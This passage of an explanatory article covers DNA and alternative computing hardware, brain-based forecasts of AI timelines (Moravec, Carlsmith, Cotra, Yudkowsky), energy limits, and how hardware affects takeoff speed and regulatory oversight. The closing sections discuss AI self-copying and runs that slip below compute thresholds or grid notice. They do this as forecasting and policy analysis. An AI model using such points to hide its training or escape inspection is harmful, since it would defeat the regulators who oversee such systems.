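2. Input A drifts into the gate and attaches to the bare end. It then competes with the cover for the next units, gaining and losing ground at random, until the cover falls off.
3. This exposes another bare stretch beside the output strand.
4. Input B attaches to that stretch and displaces the output strand in the same way.
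5. The free output strand can serve as an input to another gate, or it can trigger a fluorescent dye so that people can read the result.

Random motion brings the strands together, and they switch by sticking selectively to one another. A rod-logic gate has to resist random motion and keep its parts from sticking.

A NOT gate is harder to make, because a missing strand could mean that the input is 0 or hasn't arrived yet. The circuit in *Enzyme-driven triplex structure-based DNA logic circuits* therefore represents each bit with two kinds of strand, much as Merkle and colleagues use two links. The circuit has ten gates and finds the square roots of four-bit numbers. Its slowest reaction is half complete within 25 minutes.

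### How large and fast are DNA circuits?

DNA circuits have grown since 2011, when Lulu Qian and colleagues at Caltech made a neural network with four artificial neurons and 72 kinds of DNA molecule. By 2018, according to IEEE Spectrum, Qian and Kevin Cherry had a network with 225 kinds. It recognised the digits 1 to 9 from patterns of 20 strands, each representing a dark pixel in a 100-pixel grid. A more recent logic circuit solves quadratic equations with 30 gates and around 500 strands.

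In 2025, Cherry and Qian built a DNA network that learns from examples in the test tube. It takes 100 input bits and uses about 1,200 different pieces of DNA, according to *A profile in courage*, an essay on LessWrong. The network stores what it has learned as concentrations of molecules, then uses these to classify new inputs in the same tube (Huang and Noh, 2025, *DNA Circuits That Learn*).

DNA computing is still slow because strands have to drift until they meet. One DNA neural network took about 36 hours at 25°C, but *Accelerating DNA computing via freeze-thaw cycling* reports that repeated freezing and thawing reduced this to less than 20 minutes. As ice forms, it pushes the strands into the remaining liquid, where they meet more often.

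In September 2026, a team at Maynooth University in Ireland reported what it calls the fastest DNA computer. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Build a World-First DNA Computer That Runs Without Continuous Power*, the computer added 10 and 3 in 30 seconds, while sums with numbers in the tens of millions took up to 14 hours. The team ran ten programs, some with 100 bits, and used the same system for up to 25 calculations in a row. Short strands compete for places on a long DNA scaffold, and the team chose their sequences so that the most stable arrangement would be the correct answer. To change the program or the input, the researchers add different strands.

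After some heating and cooling, the strands compute the answer without any further supply of energy. Live Science's *Scientists build a DNA computer that can perform calculations* reports that the scientists call the system more efficient than conventional computers. This seems doubtful for arithmetic. If the drop holds 50 microlitres and needs to warm up by 60 degrees, heating the water takes about 12.5 joules, enough for an H100 to perform more than 10 trillion operations. The drop contains billions or trillions of strands, but they mostly compute the same answer.

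Adding more gates is also difficult. The transistors on a chip can all be alike because wires keep their signals apart, but DNA gates float in the same liquid. *Harnessing DNA computing and nanopore decoding for practical applications* points out that every connection therefore needs its own molecular interaction, and calls wiring up millions of molecules this way a herculean task. A thousand connections need a thousand sequences that don't stick to the wrong partners.

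Engineers can avoid some of these unwanted reactions by fixing the gates in place. Yi, Chen and Li (2026), in *A general and scalable DNA nano-chip with a fully localized architecture*, attached gates to folded DNA, so that each gate reacts mainly with its neighbours. Their circuit worked inside living cells and could trigger the cells' death. Still, according to *Chromatin‐associated condensates as an inspiration for the system architecture*, nobody has yet built a general-purpose DNA computer.

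### In the body and in a data centre

How much these difficulties matter depends on what the computer is for.

| Difficulty | In water or in the body | In a sealed, fast computer |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity | Slows rigid parts; DNA circuits can work slowly | Absent in a vacuum |
| Thermal motion | Shakes rigid parts; brings DNA strands together | Shakes rigid parts, though stiffness and cooling help |
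| Sticky surfaces | Proteins can cling to a rigid device; DNA gates depend on sticking | Only the machine's own surfaces matter |
| Manufacture | Laboratories can order DNA strands, which assemble themselves | Rigid machines need billions of precisely placed atoms |

Soft molecules have a clear advantage in the body. An hour is fast enough for a circuit that detects signs of disease, and its inputs are already molecules, so it doesn't need electronic sensors. For example, one of the gates in *An allosteric DNAzyme-Based modular system for dynamic computation and sensitive MicroRNA detection* glows only when the right combination of strands is present. Yi and colleagues' circuit can both detect and act. A rigid machine would face all the problems Jones describes and would gain little from performing a billion operations per second.

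DNA is too slow to compete with electronics as a general computer. In the 30 seconds the Maynooth system takes to add 10 and 3, a processor running at 2 gigahertz could do about 60 billion additions one after another. The system's designers say they don't intend it to replace electronics, and suggest uses in living tissue, smart materials and data storage. DNA suits storage well because, by Freitas's figures, it can hold about 10^9 bits per cubic micrometre, 100 times as many as Drexler's mechanical registers.

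Rigid machinery is the better candidate for fast computing because a vacuum and a sealed case remove much of Jones's objection. But if engineers learned to place billions of atoms exactly, they could make better transistors instead. The Sydney group already uses atomic precision for electronics. To compete, mechanical logic would have to use so much less energy than the best electronic circuits that buyers would accept slower switching.

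## How does the choice of hardware change forecasts of advanced AI?

No alternative to the conventional chip can train a leading AI model today, but many forecasts of advanced AI extend decades ahead, so forecasters have to make assumptions about future hardware. The price of hardware affects how much computation a developer can buy, and its efficiency affects how much electricity that computation takes. Forecasters have also used the brain to estimate how much computation advanced AI will need.

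### How much power does a training run take?

The power that a training run needs is

Power = computation / (time x operations per joule)

Outside estimates put the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at roughly 5 x 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size lasting 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would need about 58 megawatts, assuming hardware that performs 10^12 FLOP per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 x 10^12 FLOP per joule at its peak, but at 40% of peak, H100s would need about 100 megawatts for the chips alone.

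Hardware ten times as efficient would cut the 58 megawatts to about 6, or do ten times as much computation with the same power. If training computation grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase equals about 1.4 years of growth. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes newer Epoch AI figures that give slower growth of 3.6-fold a year, at which the same increase equals 1.8 years. Those figures mix data from 2020 to 2025 with projections of companies' plans.

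According to the same figures, better algorithms add a further threefold improvement each year. Together, the two make effective compute (computation adjusted for how well developers use it) grow 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold hardware gain equals about one year of growth, and a thousandfold gain about three.

This assumes that developers can keep adding chips and power. If their power supply stopped growing while chips improved by 40% a year, a tenfold gain would equal nearly seven years of growth in computation. Better hardware therefore changes a forecast most when power is scarce.

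### Moravec's retina

One way to estimate how much computation AI needs is to compare part of the nervous system with a program that does the same job. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina because its function is fairly well understood and robots need similar programs to see.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, uses the retina to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 10^14 instructions per second.

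The final step is the least reliable. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec says he got 10^13 in the 1980s, when he scaled up by the number of neurons instead of volume, and 10^12 in the early 1970s, when he compared the brain's switching operations with a computer's. His dates also depended on how much he thought anyone would spend. In 1974 he imagined linking a million microprocessors in a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, and thought it would take ten years and a few billion dollars. By the late 1990s he was waiting for a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 operations per second, which he expected by about 2030.

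That hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's $999 RTX 5080 reaches more than half of Moravec's target with 32-bit numbers and exceeds it with shorter ones. His robot forecasts have been less accurate. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected general-purpose robots to start work between 2000 and 2010 and become cheap enough for some households. He expected them to reason like people only in the 2030s, after they had learned to see and move. AI can already solve hard mathematical problems, though robots still struggle in an ordinary kitchen.

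### Carlsmith's four methods

In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. He compared this to studying an old bridge to learn how many bricks would be enough for a new one. The answer doesn't give the minimum, because a better design might need fewer.

Carlsmith put most weight on estimating the computation needed to imitate the brain's mechanisms. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and its neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, its synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought that learning would probably fit within this range and that other kinds of signalling would add little.

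A second method scales up from a program that does part of the brain's work. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second. Carlsmith's middle guesses, which he calls "very made-up", are that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex and that a network would need 100 times as much computation to fully match people at it. If the visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, matching the whole brain would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second.

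His third method uses the Landauer limit to look for an upper bound. The fourth is based on how fast the brain moves information, and he mostly left it to others. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that signals in the brain cross 18 to 640 trillion connections each second. The best supercomputer of 2014 reached 23 trillion on a comparable test.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. In 2020, reaching 10^15 took about ten Nvidia V100 chips, at $10,000 each. Since 2022, a single H100 has been able to do it. As Carlsmith warned, having enough hardware to run such a system doesn't mean anyone can create it, and training a system takes far more computation than running it.

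### Cotra's model

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work to estimate when a developer could afford the training. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defines transformative AI as software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and in particular makes economic growth ten times faster. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, shared a model that works roughly like this, going by Rohin Shah's summary in the comments:

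1. Take 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, and multiply by ten to allow for AI being less efficient.
2. Estimate how many weights a network that uses 10^16 FLOP per second would have. The middle estimate is 3 x 10^14.
3. Use the way existing networks scale to estimate how many training examples it needs, which comes to about 10^13.
4. Multiply by the horizon H, the number of seconds the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The total is about 10^29 x H FLOP. (Cotra's own distributions centre on ten times that.)
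5. Halve the requirement every two to three years as algorithms improve.
6. Compare it with what money can buy. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years up to a cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

H could be one second for predicting the next word, or decades for a task such as scientific research. Cotra therefore used three ranges for H and added three other biological anchors. The last column of the table, which is not from Cotra, gives the result of the power formula for a 100-day run at 10^12 FLOP per joule.

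| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight | Power (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 0.0012 |
| Short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% | 12 |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 120 |
| Medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 x 10^34 | 30% | 3,500 |
| Long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% | 1.2 million |
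| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 12 billion |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these would be enough. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* swaps the weights for the short and long horizons and puts the chance of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030 and 47% before 2050. Cotra rounded the median year of 2052 to 2050.

The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. With today's chips and the algorithms of 2020, only the lifetime anchor is feasible. The medium horizon would require 12 terawatts even with chips 200 times as efficient as the H100, the limit Ho and colleagues estimated. Cotra's forecast therefore depended on much better algorithms as well as better hardware.

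### How the model has fared

Her assumptions about hardware and spending were good. If a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, the price trend she assumed gives 4 x 10^17 in 2025, so a $1 billion training run would use 4 x 10^26 FLOP. That is close to the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, somewhat faster than the 32% she assumed.

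Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a comparison by John Crox, who found that Cotra had assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI measured 200%. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, but later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. Overall, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year in her model instead of 10.7-fold.

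On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms contributed nearly half of that 10.7-fold growth. Cheaper hardware contributed about a sixth, if we use the 49% figure for price. More spending and longer training runs made up the rest.

After five years in which algorithms improved threefold a year, the Grok 4 run is equivalent to about 1.2 x 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If these rates continue, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor in late 2030. Crox got a similar date of 2030 by putting Epoch AI's figures into a later version of Cotra's model. Reaching an anchor wouldn't guarantee transformative AI, though. The 2030 run would also need about 8 gigawatts for 100 days, more than New York City uses on average, even if chips improve by 40% a year. Hardware ten times as efficient would bring the run below 1 gigawatt, so whether the trend continues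 could depend on such hardware.

Recent forecasts rely less on comparisons with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces that method from Moravec and Kurzweil to Cotra, but bases its own forecast on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

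Cotra, who now works at METR, has also come to expect faster progress. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative a month later. None of these forecasts assumes that AI will need brain-like hardware.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that AI would use computation so differently from a brain that the amount a brain uses is almost no help in estimating how much AI needs. He also expected new methods to change the requirement in ways that no smooth trend in algorithms could capture. In 1900 nobody could build an aeroplane, and by 1920 many people could, but a trend in engine prices would not have shown what they had to learn in between.

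He added that people had been making such forecasts for decades and tended to put advanced AI about 30 years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050, published in 2020, fits this pattern exactly. Moravec's forecasts fit it only partly, since in 1974 he thought ten years could be enough.

The evidence so far partly supports both Cotra and Yudkowsky. No new method has replaced deep learning, and progress since 2020 has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky expected advanced AI well before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find another method. Most forecasters now agree with him about the date.

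*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the choice of anchor hardly mattered. Cotra's estimate barely changes if we keep only the human brain, with a horizon of hours to days. Fast growth helps explain why even a poor anchor can give a useful date. With 10.7-fold growth a year, an anchor wrong by a factor of 100 moves the date by about two years. Still, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* fairly objects that a range of over 20 orders of magnitude shouldn't make anyone much more certain than before.

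### Must AI use as much energy as a brain?

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the mind's storage and processing ability would need more than 10 terawatts, and that closing the gap with the brain would take about 120 years. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, estimated that computers at the time used an average of 25 billionths of a joule per operation. At that rate, 10 terawatts would power 4 x 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of what the brain does. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second, hardware that performs 10^12 FLOP per joule would need 1 kilowatt, a ten-billionth of Krauss's figure.

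Sandberg's main argument is that AI's energy needs don't have to match the brain's. A detailed simulation of a neuron takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, while a simpler one takes 13 and may still reproduce the behaviour that matters. A computer sorts a list of 1,000 items in microseconds, but a person might need an hour because they have to handle each item with slow, general-purpose thinking. The brain shows that a system can think on 20 watts, but other systems might need much less or much more.

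Measurements of current AI show that a model can use less energy than a person's brain on one task and many times more on another.

### Would limits on hardware slow a takeoff?

The brain's distance from the physical limits could also affect takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cannell gives this as a reason for writing *Brain Efficiency*. If the brain is close to the practical limits on energy, size and speed, then AI that matches it on equally efficient hardware would gain little from better hardware. To become ten times more capable through computation, it would need about ten times more chips and electricity. If the brain is a million times less efficient than the limits allow, an AI could redesign its hardware and do far more with the same power.

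Physics only partly supports this argument, because Cannell's limits apply to conventional switches and wires. He argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that reversible computers are irrelevant, since Yudkowsky had blamed the brain's inefficiency on the ions that neurons pump. This answers what Yudkowsky wrote, but it doesn't rule out a future AI using reversible hardware.

New hardware takes time to develop, even when physical limits are far away. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2018) estimates that the brain uses about 10^-15 joules per operation, and that physics would allow conventional digital hardware to use about 10^-18, a thousandth as much. But Takahashi argues that an AI would have to test new physical effects in experiments, which can go only as fast as the physical processes involved, and that simulating matter in enough detail usually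 takes longer than observing it. Even if an AI could design a better chip in an afternoon, a factory could still take months to make it.

A fast takeoff may not need better hardware. Algorithms have been improving threefold a year with people doing most of the research, and AI that could do this research might make them improve faster.

More copies would help too. The 58-megawatt cluster performs 5.8 x 10^19 FLOP per second. If matching a person takes 10^15 FLOP per second, the developer could run about 58,000 copies on it as soon as training ended. If it takes Cotra's 10^16, the developer could run 5,800. At the lower requirement, each copy would use 1 kilowatt, 50 times as much power as a brain. The copies could work day and night and share what they learned.

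Taalas's HC1 already generates text thousands of times faster than people talk, although its model is small and far from human level in most respects.

Limits on efficiency would matter more later. A billion copies at 1 kilowatt each would need a terawatt, more than a quarter of the world's electricity. So if Cannell is right about the limits, AI could still go from nothing to tens of thousands of tireless researchers very quickly, and its growth would slow only when it required new power stations.

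### What shortages do for alternative hardware

The leading models of 2024 to 2026 all used conventional digital chips, either GPUs or similar processors such as Google's TPUs. Developers improved them with more chips, better algorithms and, from 2024, more computation for reasoning through each answer. The evidence so far therefore counts against the claim that AI would stall without brain-like hardware.

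Shortages of power and memory have strengthened the case for alternatives. When power is plentiful, efficiency is worth little to a buyer, because five years of electricity adds only about a tenth to the price of an H100. Few developers would rewrite their software to save that. But a data centre that can't get a larger grid connection could do ten times as much work with chips ten times as efficient. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

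The shortage of stacked memory helps chips that hold the whole model themselves, such as NorthPole and HC1. Both are made on older production lines, so they don't compete with GPUs for the most advanced factories. However, NorthPole needs far more silicon than a GPU to hold the same model, and neither chip can replace GPUs for training large models. Such hardware is more likely to make finished models cheaper to run than to make the next one arrive sooner.

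Shortages of memory and power may end before the more radical proposals are ready. Memory makers can open new factories within a few years, and developers can build their own power plants. A shortage that ends in 2029 won't help much with developing reversible or molecular computers that need another decade of research.

### Could regulators still see inside?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that neuromorphic AI might be the riskiest route to advanced AI, worse than copying a whole human brain or designing an AI from scratch. A faithful copy might keep human motives, and a designer might understand a system built on clear principles. Neuromorphic AI could lack both advantages if its builders borrowed pieces of the brain without understanding how they fit together.

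Bostrom used "neuromorphic" to describe the design of a mind rather than the chip it runs on. A program copied from the cortex would be neuromorphic in his sense even if it ran on a GPU, so a language model doesn't become neuromorphic by running on Loihi 2. Part of his worry already applies to ordinary AI, because developers don't fully understand the networks that training produces.

Hardware affects how easily researchers can inspect what a system has learned. On a GPU they can read every weight, save the state of the model, and run the same model through thousands of tests. Rager and Webster discuss hardware that would make this much harder. Its maker puts a drop of liquid full of tiny wires on a surface, and the wires settle across one another at random. Electrical signals then change the junctions where the wires touch. Electrodes at a few points can't show directly what every junction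 is doing. Each network is also unique, so an inspector who found one device safe would have to start again with the next.

An AI that depended on one particular tangle of wires would at least be more secure, because it couldn't copy itself to another computer and nobody could steal it over the internet. Hard-wired chips like HC1 offer a milder version of the same tradeoff. Their main weights are hard to tamper with, but correcting a dangerous fault in those weights requires a new chip.

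Rager and Webster knew of no research on interpreting AI at the level of hardware, and noted that the 97-page roadmap on neuromorphic computing by Christensen and colleagues contains one paragraph on misaligned AI. They acknowledged that this problem isn't urgent, because nanowire networks mostly have short-term memory and nobody can yet control how the networks rewire themselves.

Rules based on training computation face a more immediate problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. More efficient hardware wouldn't change the number of operations in a training run, but it would let more developers reach these thresholds and make them harder to detect. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 12 megawatts. Hardware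 ten times as efficient would need 1.2 megawatts, about as much as 1,000 American homes, and a grid operator might not notice it.

Better algorithms undermine the thresholds on any hardware. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take only about 4 x 10^24 FLOP three years later, which is below both thresholds.

Unusual hardware makes computation harder to count. Analog arrays and networks of p-bits don't perform floating-point operations, so regulators would have to agree on an equivalent, though the EU can also designate a model on other grounds. American export controls have a similar gap. The 2023 rules score a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the length of its numbers in bits, which puts the H100 at more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. But the rules apply to chips with digital processing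 units, so a fully analog chip might not be covered.

Governments can track GPUs because only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Rager and Webster warn that self-assembled hardware might not need such a factory, and that hobbyists might one day make it from kits. Regulators would then have to rely more on testing what finished systems can do, which works on any kind of hardware but can begin only after someone has built the system.
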